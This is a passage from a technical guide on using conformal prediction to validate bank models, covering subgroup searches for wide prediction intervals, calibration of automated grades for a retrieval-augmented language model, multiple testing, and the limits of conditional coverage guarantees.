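The search begins with a prediction interval or set for every test case. The paper uses CQR for numerical outcomes. For classes, the score in its procedure is one minus the probability the model gives the true label, although its conclusion refers to adaptive prediction sets. Each test case is then assigned a number r, which is the width of its interval or the size of its set.

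The candidate subgroups are defined by conditions on the features. A yes/no feature gives two conditions, and a feature with m categories gives m. For a numerical feature, the search tries many cut-offs and keeps the best condition of the form "at most this value" and the best of the form "above this value". It can then add a second condition, which produces subgroups such as "more than five acres and built before 1950". The paper stops at two conditions to keep the descriptions readable. To guard against overfitting, it also drops any subgroup with less than a minimum percentage of the records, but it doesn't give that percentage.

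The score for a subgroup S is called relative average uncertainty loss (RAUL):

RAUL(S) = average r over all cases − average r in S.

A negative score means the intervals in S are wider than average. When the bank scaled the errors of the 19 homes by difficulty, the urban intervals were $35,000 wide and the rural ones $140,000, with an average of about $73,700. Rural homes therefore have a RAUL of about −66,300 and urban homes about +38,700. The paper runs the search twice on each dataset, minimizing RAUL to find the subgroups with the widest intervals and maximizing it to find those with the narrowest.

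None of these steps requires the outcomes of the test cases, so a bank could search this month's loan applications for regions with wide intervals without waiting years to see who repays. If the model is already built, the bank could use widths from residual quantiles instead of CQR.

The paper tested the search with neural networks on seven public datasets. The table gives the average r, calculated from the published scores, for all cases and for the most extreme subgroups. In the first four rows, r is a number of labels, and in the other three it is an interval width in the units of the outcome.

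| Dataset | Records | All cases | Narrowest subgroup | Widest subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine quality | 4,898 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| News popularity | 39,644 | 8.4 | 1.3 | 10.0 |
| Helena (anonymized, 100 classes) | 65,196 | 33.3 | 3.3 | 51.1 |
| Forest cover type | 581,012 | 1.09 | 1.00 | 1.88 |
| MIMIC-III (intensive care) | 7,414 | 319 | 183 | 433 |
| California housing | 20,640 | 279,401 | 228,168 | 396,603 |
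| Year (audio features of songs) | 515,345 | 25.2 | 15.1 | 43.5 |

The California result is the closest to a bank's problem. Each record describes a district rather than a single home. Intervals were widest, 42% above the average, in districts with a median income above $69,440 and a median housing age above 46.3 years. They were narrowest, 18% below the average, in districts with more than about 3,970 residents but at most about 1,350 households. A validator could take the first description to the model's developers and ask what they know about wealthy neighbourhoods with old housing.

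Some of the other results are less informative. In the news data, the prediction sets for the widest subgroup contained all ten possible labels, but the average set contained more than eight. The model could rule out few labels anywhere, so the whole model needs attention more than any one region does.

The lists of top subgroups also contain near-duplicates, so a validator who counted the entries would overestimate the number of separate weaknesses. The three California subgroups with the widest intervals all combine high income with old housing and differ only in their cut-offs. For news articles, one of the subgroups with the widest intervals requires a high score on a certain topic and an absolute title sentiment of at most 1, but the second condition excludes nothing because absolute sentiment can't exceed 1.

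Some of the subgroups may also be very small. In the wine data, the second and third widest subgroups have an average set size of 4.000 labels. Large groups seldom average a whole number so precisely, especially one that is neither the smallest nor the largest set size in the dataset. RAUL doesn't account for size, so 30 homes with an average width of $140,000 outrank 3,000 homes with an average of $135,000, although a bank would probably care more about the 3,000. Multiplying each group's difference by the square root of its size, as some related searches do, would put the larger group first.

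The paper uses the same test records to find its subgroups and to measure their interval widths, and it does not report whether the differences in width persist on new records.

### Topics and question types in a bank's language model

When a bank uses a language model to answer questions about its documents, there are no columns such as land or income to define regions by. *Human-Calibrated Automated Testing and Validation of Generative Language Models* (Sudjianto, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses topics and question types as regions instead. Its framework is for retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant passages in a collection of documents and the language model then writes an answer based on them.

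The framework defines topics by converting each document into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and grouping similar documents into clusters. It samples documents from every cluster so that the test includes rare topics that a random sample of questions might miss. A language model then writes questions about the sampled documents, from simple factual questions to ones that require information from several places.

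The framework then automatically grades each answer on qualities such as relevance, completeness and groundedness (whether the retrieved passages support the answer). One way to measure groundedness is to match each sentence of the answer to the most similar sentence in the passages and average the similarities. Sudjianto and colleagues prefer such measures to using a second language model as the judge, because a judge model might make the same mistakes as the model it grades and would be hard to explain to a regulator.

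To find weaknesses, the validator compares the grades by topic, by question type, and then by both together. A model may handle simple questions about a topic well but fail on questions that combine several documents. The comparison has the same purpose as the two-condition search, but it uses the grades instead of the size of a prediction set.

The framework uses conformal prediction at a different point, when checking the automatic grades against human judgement. People label a sample of answers, for example 1 for "grounded" and 0 for "not grounded". A logistic regression or a similar model turns the automatic grade into a probability that a person would choose 1. The conformal scores come from a separate sample of labelled answers. Each score is one minus the model's probability for the label the person chose. At an alpha of 0.1, the resulting sets of labels contain the human label for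 at least 90% of answers, on average.

The calibration therefore applies to the grader, and the guarantee doesn't cover how often the language model answers correctly. For example, if q is 0.7, an answer with a 0.92 probability of being judged grounded gets the set {1}, one with 0.55 gets {0, 1}, and one with 0.12 gets {0}. The last answer is probably bad, but its set has only one label because the grader gives the other label a low probability. Sudjianto and colleagues recommend further review for answers whose set has both labels or none.

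Suppose that among 100 answers about mortgage fees, 60 get {1}, 35 get {0} and 5 get {0, 1}, while among 100 answers about card disputes, 60 get {1}, 5 get {0} and 35 get {0, 1}. The language model does badly on mortgage fees, but a validator who looked for wide sets, as with house prices, could easily pick out card disputes instead. The wide sets there mean that the automatic grades can't be trusted, and the bank needs people to read those answers before it knows how good they are.

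Sudjianto and colleagues don't report how often the sets contained the human label in practice. They warn that poor topic clusters could leave parts of the collection untested, and that a small or uniform sample of human labels limits the calibration. The test also differs from real use because a language model wrote the questions. If customers ask different kinds of questions, their questions are not exchangeable with the calibration sample, and the 90% coverage guarantee no longer applies to them.

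### Where to set the threshold

PiML's multiple of 1.1 is a convention, and other values can give very different regions. If interval widths follow a bell curve with an average of $100,000 and a standard deviation of $20,000, a multiple of 1.1 flags 31% of homes, 1.2 flags 16%, and 1.5 flags fewer than 1%. The choice matters much less when the widths form two clear clusters. With the scaled intervals for the 19 homes, any multiple from 0.5 to 1.9 flags exactly the seven rural homes. Trying several multiples is therefore a quick way to check whether a region has a natural boundary.

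A threshold based on the average has a more basic limitation: it only compares cases with each other. It therefore flags no cases when a model is equally poor everywhere, and many when an excellent model's interval widths are slightly uneven.

The bank could instead set a threshold in dollars, based on its lending decision. If it lends $240,000 against a home valued at $300,000, it might flag any home whose interval extends below $240,000. With the scaled intervals, the lower limit for a home at that value is $282,500 if it is urban and $230,000 if it is rural, so the bank would flag only the rural home. A loan officer can understand and dispute this threshold more easily than one of 1.1 times the average.

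### Small groups

Raising the threshold leaves fewer unreliable cases, and PSI tends to grow when one of the groups is small. Even if a feature has nothing to do with the widths, the share of cases in each bin will differ a little between the two groups by chance. With B bins and groups of n and m cases, these chance differences produce an average PSI of roughly (B − 1) × (1/n + 1/m). For ten bins and groups of 200 and 600, that is 0.06. For groups of 40 and 760, it is about 0.24, which is close to the 0.25 that banks often treat as a major shift when they monitor a model. Both datasets are usually large in monitoring, so that rule of thumb can mislead here. A validator can find a benchmark by randomly shuffling the reliable and unreliable labels many times and recalculating the PSI each time.

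Combining features quickly makes groups small. Five features with four bins each give 1,024 combinations, more than the bank's 800 homes. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that the usual method of checking coverage group by group has this problem. Their alternative, Conformal Prediction Assessment, trains a model to estimate the probability of coverage for each case, so each estimate can draw on similar cases. The validator still has to translate those estimates into a region that people can understand.

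### Many regions searched on the same data

A search also compares many candidates. With eight numerical features, nine cut-offs for each and two directions, there are 144 single conditions and 9,072 pairs of conditions on different features. Some of these regions will look bad by chance, and the search selects the ones that look worst.

Chance alone can make a model's errors look much larger in one small region than in others. Suppose a bank has 25,000 sales, 25 in each of 1,000 postcodes, and its model is equally accurate in all of them. Absolute errors average $21,500 in every postcode, with a standard deviation of $18,000. The average of 25 errors then varies by chance with a standard deviation of $3,600, so the worst of the 1,000 postcodes will typically show an average of about $33,000, more than 50% above the true figure.

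The remedy is to write down the region's definition and then test it on cases not used in the search. If the bank collects 25 new sales from the worst postcode, their average error will probably be close to $21,500 again. The bank might treat the weakness as confirmed only if the new average exceeds $27,400, a level that chance alone would reach about 5% of the time.

| Worst postcode in the search | Average error in the search | Expected average on 25 new sales | Chance of confirmation |
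|---|---|---|---|
| Looks weak by luck | $33,000 | $21,500 | about 5% |
| Really is weak | $33,000 | $33,000 | about 94% |

These figures are approximate because errors are usually skewed. With only ten new sales, the bank would have to raise the cut-off to about $30,900 to keep false alarms at 5%, and it would then confirm a real weakness only about 65% of the time. Testing more regions also makes real weaknesses harder to confirm. If the bank tests the ten worst postcodes and wants at most a 5% chance of any false alarm, it can allow 0.5% for each. The cut-off for 25 sales then rises to about $30,800, and the chance of confirming a real weakness falls to about 73%. If the validator adjusts the region's boundaries after seeing the new sales, this counts as another search, and the adjusted region must be tested on another set of fresh cases.

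Interval widths come from an auxiliary model, so a region found by searching for wide intervals may reflect that model's mistakes. If the auxiliary model learned from a few farmhouses that happened to have large errors, it will give wide intervals to all similar farmhouses, including new ones. Averaging the widths on new cases would repeat the mistake, so it can't confirm the region. To confirm it, the bank has to wait for outcomes, which the search can do without, and compare the actual errors inside and outside the region.

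The validator could split PiML's evaluation data in two, using one half to find regions and the other to confirm them. With 800 homes, each half would have 400. A region that contains 5% of homes would then have about 20 in the second half, enough to confirm a large difference in errors but not a modest one.

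## Does a wide interval mean that the model is wrong there?

A wide interval means that the auxiliary model predicts large or scattered errors, which doesn't by itself show that the main model is wrong. The main model may be at fault, or the outcome may vary for reasons that the data do not record. A narrow interval doesn't show that the main model is right either, because errors can be large and consistent at the same time.

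Suppose a bank's model values four types of home, and the bank builds its intervals from residual quantiles. The table gives the range that contains the middle 90% of residuals (sale price minus valuation) for each type, in thousands of dollars. The figures are invented, and we assume the auxiliary model has learned these ranges correctly, so calibration barely changes them.

| Homes | State of the model | Middle 90% of residuals | Width |
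|---|---|---|---|
| Terraced houses | Sound | −8 to +8 | 16 |
| Farmhouses | Sound, but prices depend on wells that the data leave out | −46 to +46 | 92 |
| Riverside homes | Faulty: overvalues low-lying homes by about 40 and undervalues the rest by about 40 | −46 to +46 | 92 |
| New flats | Faulty: overvalues almost every flat by about 20 | −23 to −17 | 6 |

If the four types are equally common, the average width is $51,500, and a threshold of 1.1 times the average flags the farmhouses and the riverside homes. As a test for model faults, this is right for two of the four types. It wrongly flags the farmhouses, which the model values as well as the data allow, and misses the flats, which the model almost always overvalues. The farmhouse flag is still useful to a loan officer, since any one farmhouse may sell for far less than its valuation, but the developers can't remove it by improving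 the model.

### Telling noise from a fault when the interval is wide

The farmhouses and the riverside homes have identical intervals, but the recorded features could predict the residuals only for the riverside homes. If the data include each home's height above the river, a challenger model (a second model trained for comparison) could learn that low-lying homes sell for less than their valuations, and it would then make smaller errors on new sales. The riverside intervals are wide only because the auxiliary model missed this pattern too. If it had used height, it would have given low-lying homes a narrow interval below the valuation and the others a narrow interval above it. No challenger could predict the farmhouse residuals without data on wells.

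If a challenger model succeeds on fresh sales, that shows the problem was in the original model. Failure is weaker evidence that the problem is noise in the data, because the challenger may have missed the same pattern as the original.

The bank could also collect more information, for example by surveying the wells of a few hundred farmhouses, and check whether the average interval width falls. Zhang and Bates (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain*, prove a related result that covers only classification. When a classifier receives additional information, the reduction in the size of its prediction sets lies between two measures of how informative the addition is, apart from errors due to limited calibration data and an imperfect model. The result may depend on the measure, since they found in an experiment that chose features one at a time that set-size reduction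 and mutual information, the standard measure, can rank features differently.

Noise and ignorance are especially hard to separate when a model outputs only probabilities. A PD of 0.5 could mean that half of many similar borrowers defaulted, or that the training data contained no similar borrowers and the model produced a number in the middle. Javanmardi, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty* that ordinary probabilistic classifiers can represent outcome noise but not model ignorance.

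### A narrow interval in the wrong place

The model values a new flat at $300,000, but the interval runs from $277,000 to $283,000, entirely below that valuation. The interval is the narrowest of the four types, so a flag based on width misses the fault. A validator can find such cases by calculating the shift, which is the midpoint of the interval minus the model's output. For the flats the shift is −$20,000, more than six times half the interval's width.

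A consistent error of this kind can matter more to a bank than a larger random one. Over 1,000 flats, the model overstates the bank's collateral by about $20 million. If the errors on 1,000 farmhouses are independent, they largely cancel, and the total would typically be off by less than $1 million.

CQR would give the flat about the same interval. If errors are bell-shaped around their average, scaled absolute errors would give it a margin of about $32,000 on each side of the valuation, compared with about $6,000 for a terraced house at the same price. The bank would then see that the flats have larger errors, but not that the model nearly always overvalues them.

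An interval can be shifted even when the model estimates the average price correctly. If a few farmhouses sell for far more than the rest, the residuals might run from −$20,000 to +$60,000, with a midpoint of +$20,000, and still average zero. The validator should therefore check whether a shift reflects bias by averaging the signed residuals on new sales. For the flats, a handful of sales would be enough. If the model also overvalued the farmhouses by $20,000, their interval would run from −$66,000 to +$26,000, and the bank would need about 16 sales for an 80% chance of detecting the overvaluation.

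### Narrow intervals where data are sparse

An interval can also be narrow because the auxiliary model was trained on too few similar cases to estimate how large the errors are. Tree-based quantile models are especially prone to this. A tree divides homes by cut-offs on their features and gives every home in the same final group the same estimate. If its highest cut-off on land is 30 acres, a 500-acre estate gets the same width as an otherwise identical 35-acre farm, even if the training data contain no home above 50 acres. Calibration can't correct this when the calibration set has no such estates either.

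*Epistemic Uncertainty in Conformal Scores* (Cabezas, Santos and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates the problem on simulated data with one feature. Most of the cases lie in two dense regions with little noise. The middle region is noisier and has fewer cases, with almost none near its two edges. Two methods that vary the interval width, one of them based on scaled errors, correctly gave wider intervals in the noisy middle. Near its edges, they had too little data, so they underestimated the spread and gave narrow intervals.

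Ignorance may even be high where noise is low. *Integrating Uncertainty Awareness into Conformalized Quantile Regression* (Rossellini, Barber and Willett, 2023) gives the example of a medical study in which one demographic group has a narrow range of outcomes but few members in the data. A bank might see the same with a new type of flat that sells at very steady prices but has sold only 12 times.

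### Adding model ignorance to the score

Several methods are designed to widen intervals where the model has little information. Rossellini and colleagues modify CQR, which adds the same correction to every interval. In uncertainty-aware CQR (UACQR), they train many copies of the quantile models on different samples of the training data and measure how much the copies' estimates vary for each case. UACQR-S multiplies the correction by the standard deviation of these estimates. UACQR-P instead sets each end of the interval at a percentile of the estimates, chosen using the calibration set. Both keep the usual guarantee of marginal coverage.

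In a simulation of 150 trials with 100 cases each, one end of the feature's range had little noise, few cases and a true relationship that oscillated rapidly. CQR's intervals were too narrow there and too wide at the other end. Both UACQR methods kept coverage close to 90% across the range.

The gains on real data were smaller. Rossellini and colleagues compared the methods by interval score, where lower is better. The score is the interval's width plus a penalty if the interval misses the true value, which at an alpha of 0.1 is 20 times the distance of the miss. UACQR-P had a lower average score than CQR on seven of nine datasets, by 9% on bike rentals and 6% on house prices, while UACQR-S barely differed from CQR. The benefit depends heavily on the underlying model. These tests used quantile regression forests. When Cabezas and colleagues later ran both methods with boosted trees, UACQR-P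 did worse than CQR on all 13 of their datasets, while UACQR-S did better on nine.

Cabezas and colleagues propose EPICSCORE, which can be added to any nonconformity score and therefore to a finished model.

1. Divide the calibration set into two parts and calculate the original score, such as the absolute error, for every case.
2. On the first part, fit a Bayesian model that estimates the distribution of the score for given features. Where it has few cases, many distributions fit the data, and averaging over them gives a broader distribution.
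3. For each case in the second part, find the percentile of its score within the estimated distribution for its features. This percentile is the new score.
4. Find the cut-off t from the new scores at the usual rank.
5. For a new case, convert t back into an error, using the estimated distribution for that case's features, and use this error as the margin.

If t is the 92nd percentile, the margin might be $18,000 for a terraced house and $150,000 for the 500-acre estate. In the simulation, EPICSCORE widened the intervals at the sparse edges.

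On 13 datasets, with 50 random splits of each, the best version of EPICSCORE was among the top methods on 12. On one dataset, of 21,613 home sales in King County, Washington, the average interval score was about $757,000 for constant-width intervals, $586,000 for scaled errors and $555,000 for EPICSCORE. Most of the improvement came from letting the width vary, and accounting for ignorance reduced the score by a further 5%. Because the splits were random, the test homes resembled the training homes. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about the 500-acre estate, for which the margin would depend largely on the Bayesian model's assumptions.

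Cabezas and colleagues also tested the method on photographs with 100 possible labels. They grouped the photographs by set size and reported the coverage of the worst group, with a target of 80%. Adaptive prediction sets covered 55.3% of that group and EPICSCORE covered 73.4%. EPICSCORE also gave larger sets to the 150 photographs that were most unlike the rest.

Separate estimates of outcome noise and model uncertainty are more useful to a validator than an interval's total width. *CREDO* (2026) divides each interval's width into these two parts and an allowance added by calibration. *CLEAR* (2025) estimates noise and model uncertainty separately and gives each its own multiplier. It also found that quantiles fitted to residuals give more sensible estimates of noise than quantiles fitted to outcomes, which supports the residual construction for this purpose. *PCS-UQ* (Agarwal, Xiao and colleagues,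 2025) screens out weak models, retrains the best ones on many resampled datasets and uses the spread of their outputs as the interval. Across 17 datasets, its intervals were on average over 20% narrower than those of leading conformal methods. However, these intervals describe the uncertainty of the new set of models, so a bank would still have to compare them with the output of the model it uses.

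In *What "Form" of Uncertainty Does Conformal Prediction Quantify?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and colleagues (2026) take another approach for classifiers, comparing the split method with full conformal prediction, which refits the model with each candidate label for the new case. If the model easily fits whatever label it is given, it has learned little about cases of that kind. They prove that the difference in set size between the two methods is directly connected to a Bayesian measure of ignorance. But the full method also trains on the calibration cases, which makes its sets smaller, so they separately measure how easily the model fits new labels. This measure matched the best existing methods in many of their tests. It requires access to the model's training, which a bank seldom has for a vendor's model.

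Disagreement between copies of a model cannot reveal an error that all the copies share. Rossellini and colleagues warn that their methods estimate the model's variance and therefore suit models with little bias. If the bank retrained its valuation model 100 times and every copy overvalued new flats by about $20,000, the copies would agree closely and the model would appear reliable for those flats, so the bank still needs to check for a shared error separately.

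### How well width ranks actual errors

Even perfect widths would predict individual errors poorly, because a home with a wide interval can sell close to its valuation by luck. Suppose errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, and each interval's width is proportional to the spread of errors for that home. If one home's interval is k times as wide as another's, the chance that it has the larger error is (2/π) × arctan(k).

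| The wider interval is | Chance that it has the larger error |
|---|---|
| 1.1 times as wide | 53% |
| 2 times as wide | 70% |
| 4 times as wide | 84% |

The model's error on a home just above the 1.1 threshold therefore has barely more than a 50% chance of being larger than its error on a home with an interval of average width.

Published comparisons also find that interval width gives some information about a model's error, but a limited amount. *Trajectory-Based Difficulty Scoring for Reliable Learning on Tabular Data* (2026) compared measures for choosing which outputs to accept and which to reject. The usual scale runs from 0, for a perfect ordering by error, to 1, for a random one. On the paper's regression datasets, interval widths from quantile forests scored between 0.48 and 0.51. The paper's own measure, based on how a boosted-tree model's output changes as it adds trees, was about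 as good with 100 to 300 trees and better with 1,000.

*Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions* (2026) examined formulas that stand in for slow engineering simulations. It calculated the rank correlation between interval width and absolute error for two standard test functions. Neither function has a random term, so all of the error came from the model rather than from noise. The correlation was positive for full conformal prediction, but lower than for intervals based on disagreement between models trained on resampled data.

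A bank can calculate the same correlation on its own data, but it needs enough sales. *Reliability-Centered Evaluation of Sparse Longitudinal CT Lesion-Size Forecasting with Conformal Interval Calibration* (2026) plans this test for a medical model with 38 test cases from 26 patients. With 38 independent cases, a correlation between about −0.32 and +0.32 could easily arise by chance. The study also resamples whole patients when it estimates uncertainty, because cases from one patient are not independent. A bank should likewise keep flats in the same building together when it resamples.

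Averaging over groups of cases removes much of the luck. For photographs grouped by difficulty, Jang and Lee compared the average set size with the average rank that the model gave to the true label. They measured the relationship with R², which is 1 when the group averages lie on a straight line. At an alpha of 0.1, the average R² was 0.54 for the plain probability score and 0.64 for adaptive prediction sets. At an alpha of 0.05, it was 0.68 for the plain score and 0.60 for adaptive sets. Jang and Lee's own method, which calibrates separately for each level of difficulty, reached 0.74 at both alphas. They also tested intervals for eyesight measurements predicted from photographs of the retina. There, interval width matched average error more closely with their method than with scaled errors.

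With only two labels, set size ranks cases very coarsely. It also guarantees little about accuracy, as Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025) show in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*. A method reaches 90% coverage if 90% of its sets contain both labels and the other 10% contain only the wrong one, so every single-label set, the kind that looks most certain, can be wrong. In practice, single-label sets are usually more accurate than the rest, as they were in the paper's test on seven skin conditions. Mehrtens and colleagues attribute this to the classifier's own probabilities and argue that a user who wants accurate cases should directly select those where the classifier is most confident.

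*Monte Carlo conformal prediction for quantifying uncertainty in radio galaxy classification* (2026) avoids the coarse steps by using conformal confidence, the coverage level at which a case's set grows from one label to two. For a PD model with the plain probability score, however, this measure ranks borrowers only by how far their PD is from one half, which the bank could do without conformal prediction.

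Chau and Zargarbashi (2026), in *Beyond Prediction-Set Size*, measure uncertainty using all the probability distributions compatible with the conformal output. In their experiments, which cover classification, these measures often recover ranking information that set size loses. However, they prove that for common forms of split conformal regression, such measures give the same value for every input.

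### Comparing width with observed and tolerated errors

The bank could also group cases by their observed errors, or choose the largest error it can tolerate and estimate the chance of exceeding it. The table applies these approaches to the four types of home, assuming bell-shaped noise. Amounts are in thousands of dollars.

| Homes | Interval width | Average absolute error | Average residual | Chance of an error above 15 | Chance of an error above 25 |
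|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terraced houses | 16 | 4 | 0 | 0.2% | under 0.1% |
| Farmhouses | 92 | 22 | 0 | 59% | 37% |
| Riverside homes | 92 | 40 | 0 | over 99% | over 99% |
| New flats | 6 | 20 | −20 | 99.7% | 0.3% |

Grouping by observed error measures the model's performance directly and doesn't depend on an auxiliary model. But the average absolute error is almost the same for farmhouses and flats, while interval width shows that the errors for farmhouses are scattered and the errors for flats are consistent. A bank can also compute the width for homes that haven't sold yet. Sudjianto and Zhang treat finding a model's weaknesses and assessing the reliability of its outputs as separate tasks within outcome analysis, and the flats show why a bank needs both.

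A tolerance connects the test to the bank's decision. Altieri, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Norms*, call a model unreliable for a case when the chance that its error exceeds a tolerance ε is above a chosen level. If the residual follows a bell curve with average b and standard deviation σ, that chance is

1 − Φ((ε − b)/σ) + Φ((−ε − b)/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below z. The formula includes both consistent error and noise, so it catches the flats at a tolerance of $15,000 and passes them at $25,000. Width then helps to decide what to do. A high chance with a narrow interval suggests a consistent error that the developers can correct, while a high chance with a wide interval calls for a challenger model or more data.

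In practice, the bank has to estimate this chance. Altieri and colleagues found that drawing pairs of errors from an estimated distribution and measuring how much the errors in each pair differ can improve on direct estimates. The choice of measure matters because the squared difference, which they use to illustrate the idea, averages to twice the variance and would rank the flats as the safest of the four types.

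*Distribution-free risk assessment of regression-based machine learning algorithms* (Singh, Sarna and colleagues, 2023) gets the estimate by running conformal prediction in reverse, fixing the range of acceptable outcomes and finding the smallest alpha whose prediction interval fits inside it. For the 19 urban and rural homes and a tolerance of $40,000, constant-width intervals give every home the same average risk, an alpha of 20%, because the 16th smallest error is $38,000 and the 17th is $44,000. With the scaled errors, the interval widths vary, so the same calculation gives a separate estimate for each type of home, 5% for urban and 50% for rural. In the calibration data, three of the seven rural errors exceeded $40,000, and no urban error did.

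Singh and colleagues prove that, averaged over new inputs and possible calibration sets, these estimates are at least as high as the true chance of exceeding the tolerance. They criticize an earlier method for treating the estimate for a single input as a guarantee. The true chance for a rural home could therefore be higher than the estimated 50%, although the estimate is still useful for ranking.

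A bank needs further assumptions to justify trusting a model in one region. *Identifying regions of trusted predictions* (Ananthakrishnan, Ben-David and colleagues, 2021) combines conformal prediction with selective classification, in which a model may decline to answer. Its framework lets the user require a level of confidence for a single case or a whole sub-population, and it separates different sources of uncertainty in learning. The paper also shows how common assumptions about the data can justify trusting a model's outputs. For example, a bank might assume that prices change gradually with the amount of land. It would then have reason to trust a valuation at 35 acres if many homes of about that size have sold, but little reason to trust one at 500 acres.

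## Does the coverage guarantee hold inside each region?

The coverage guarantee can fail inside a region because marginal coverage is an average of the regional coverages, weighted by each region's share of cases. If coverage is 95% for 80% of a bank's homes and 70% for the other 20%, marginal coverage is 90%.

The size of a region limits how low its coverage can fall, because the misses in one region can't outnumber the misses overall. If a region contains a share δ of the cases, its miss rate is at most alpha divided by δ. At an alpha of 0.1, a region with half of the homes has coverage of at least 80%, and a region with a fifth of them has at least 50%. In a region with a tenth of the homes or fewer, coverage could be as low as 0%.

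Such shortfalls also occur in practice. Agarwal and colleagues tested conformal methods on 17 datasets. Every method reached the 90% target overall, but popular ones missed it in subgroups. Their own method had worse subgroup coverage when they corrected the intervals by adding a constant than when they multiplied the widths. CQR also adds a constant, so a validator who uses it has particular reason to check coverage in each region.

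### Why no method can promise coverage for every input

Ideally, the interval for every home would have a 90% chance of containing the sale price, with no assumptions about how prices are distributed. Vladimir Vovk in 2012, and Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman in 2014, proved that no useful method can guarantee this. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) restates their result that if the features vary continuously, as exact plot size does, any method with this guarantee produces intervals of infinite expected length at almost every input. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that with a 90% guarantee, the interval for any given home has at least a 90% chance of being infinitely long. A bank could do as well without using its data, by giving an interval that includes every price 90% of the time and an empty one otherwise.

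The proof works for any home and any price, such as $1 billion. It compares the real housing market with a hypothetical one that is identical except that one sale in a million is a home with exactly the chosen home's features, sold for $1 billion. The real market has essentially no chance of producing exactly these features, so in the hypothetical market every home that has them sells for $1 billion. A method that is valid in every market must therefore include $1 billion in this home's interval at least 90% of the time.

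But the bank can't tell which market it is in, because the chance that its 1,000 past sales include even one strange sale is at most 0.1%. The method must therefore include $1 billion at least 89.9% of the time in the real market too. Making the strange sales rarer brings this figure as close to 90% as we like, and the same argument works for every other price.

The conclusion applies to ordinary markets as well as strange ones, because a method that has to be valid in every market must allow for the strange ones even when the data come from an ordinary one. It doesn't apply if the features take only a few values. A bank that recorded only "urban" or "rural" could guarantee coverage for each type of home, given enough sales. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) lists similar impossibility results for intervals for the mean or median outcome at each input,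 so estimating the typical price instead of the actual one doesn't avoid the problem.

### Why covering every large region is also too much to ask

Barber and colleagues tried the weaker goal of covering every region that contains at least a share δ of the cases. A crude way for the bank to achieve this is to run ordinary conformal prediction with an alpha of 0.1 × δ, because such a region's miss rate is at most the overall miss rate divided by δ. For regions with at least 10% of the homes, that means using 99% intervals instead of 90% ones. If the errors follow the same bell curve everywhere, the intervals become 57% wider for every home, including those the model values well.

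Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better than this, because "every region" includes very contrived ones. When no two homes have exactly the same features, any list of individual homes counts as a region, including the list of homes that will sell for surprisingly little. To cover that region, the intervals would have to include those surprisingly low prices, which useful intervals leave out.

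Restricting the regions can make the problem manageable. Barber and colleagues measure how varied a collection of regions is by its VC dimension, the largest number of points that the regions can separate in every possible way. For regions on one side of a straight boundary, this is the number of features plus one. If the VC dimension is small compared with the number of cases in the smallest region, good intervals are possible under some further assumptions. A validator's short list of regions, each defined by one or two conditions, is far simpler than the collections that make good intervals impossible.

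### Calibrating each region separately

If the regions don't overlap, the bank can run the calibration step separately in each one. This is called Mondrian conformal prediction. The earlier rank argument still works, because a new rural home is exchangeable with the rural homes in the calibration set. Each region therefore gets its own guarantee of at least 90% coverage.

The bank can use the training data to choose the regions, but not the calibration scores.

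For the 12 urban homes in the running example, the rank is 13 × 0.9 = 11.7, which rounds up to 12. The 12th smallest urban error is $20,000, so every urban home gets an interval of plus or minus $20,000 instead of $52,000. For the seven rural homes, the rank is 8 × 0.9 = 7.2, which rounds up to 8. There is no eighth error, so the rural interval is infinite.

A region needs at least 1/alpha − 1 calibration cases for a finite interval. The table shows how this minimum rises as the bank allows fewer misses.

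| Alpha | Minimum cases in the region | Urban margin (12 homes) | Rural margin (7 homes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4 | $17,000 | $70,000 |
| 0.1 | 9 | $20,000 | infinite |
| 0.05 | 19 | infinite | infinite |
| 0.01 | 99 | infinite | infinite |

An infinite interval is no use to a loan officer, but it shows a validator that seven sales are too few to support a 90% claim about rural homes. The $52,000 margin hid this shortage because it was calculated from urban and rural sales together. Even nine cases are barely enough. At an alpha of 0.1, a region with 9 to 18 cases gets its largest error as the margin, so one unusual sale can set the width for the whole region.

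Smaller regions describe local errors more closely but contain fewer cases. *Bin-Conditional Conformal Prediction of Fatalities from Armed Conflict* (Randahl, Williams and Hegre, 2025) discusses this trade-off for bins of outcome values. The estimated margin is imprecise and may be too wide if a bin has too few cases, but coverage can still be uneven inside a bin that is too broad. The same applies to a bank's regions, where 90% coverage among rural homes could combine 95% for cottages with 75% for farms.

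Bins based on the outcome also need a different procedure, because nobody knows a new case's bin until its outcome is observed. Randahl and colleagues compare each candidate outcome with the calibration cases in its own bin, and the accepted outcomes may form several separate intervals. The same idea can guarantee coverage among borrowers who default.

### How far coverage varies with the calibration sample

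Like marginal coverage, a region's actual coverage depends on which calibration cases the bank happens to have, and it varies more when there are few of them. Urban coverage follows a beta distribution, as before, with parameters 12 and 1. Its mean is 92.3%, but there is a 28% chance that actual coverage is below 90% and a 7% chance that it is below 80%.

Angelopoulos and colleagues give a formula for the variance of this coverage, alpha × (1 − alpha) / (n + 2), which is exact when (n + 1) × alpha is a whole number and close otherwise. At an alpha of 0.1, the standard deviation is about 3 percentage points with 100 calibration cases and about 1 point with 1,000. A bank with ten regions of 100 calibration cases each should expect the lowest coverage among them to be about 85%, even if it calibrated every region correctly.

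A bank that wants more certainty can use a larger score as the margin. With 100 cases, the usual choice is the 91st smallest score. Choosing the 96th instead gives a more than 95% chance that the region's actual coverage is at least 90%. This stricter guarantee requires at least 29 cases, while the ordinary one requires at least nine.

### Regions that overlap

Many useful regions overlap. A farmhouse built in 1920 is both rural and old, so calibrating each group separately would mean putting it in only one group or creating a smaller one for old rural homes. Barber and colleagues propose calculating a margin for each group and giving each home the largest margin from the groups it belongs to. This is safe but can make the intervals much wider than necessary.

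*Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023) avoids most of this excess by fitting the margins for all the groups together. With the absolute error as the score, the method works as follows.

1. List the groups, for example all homes, rural homes and homes built before 1950.
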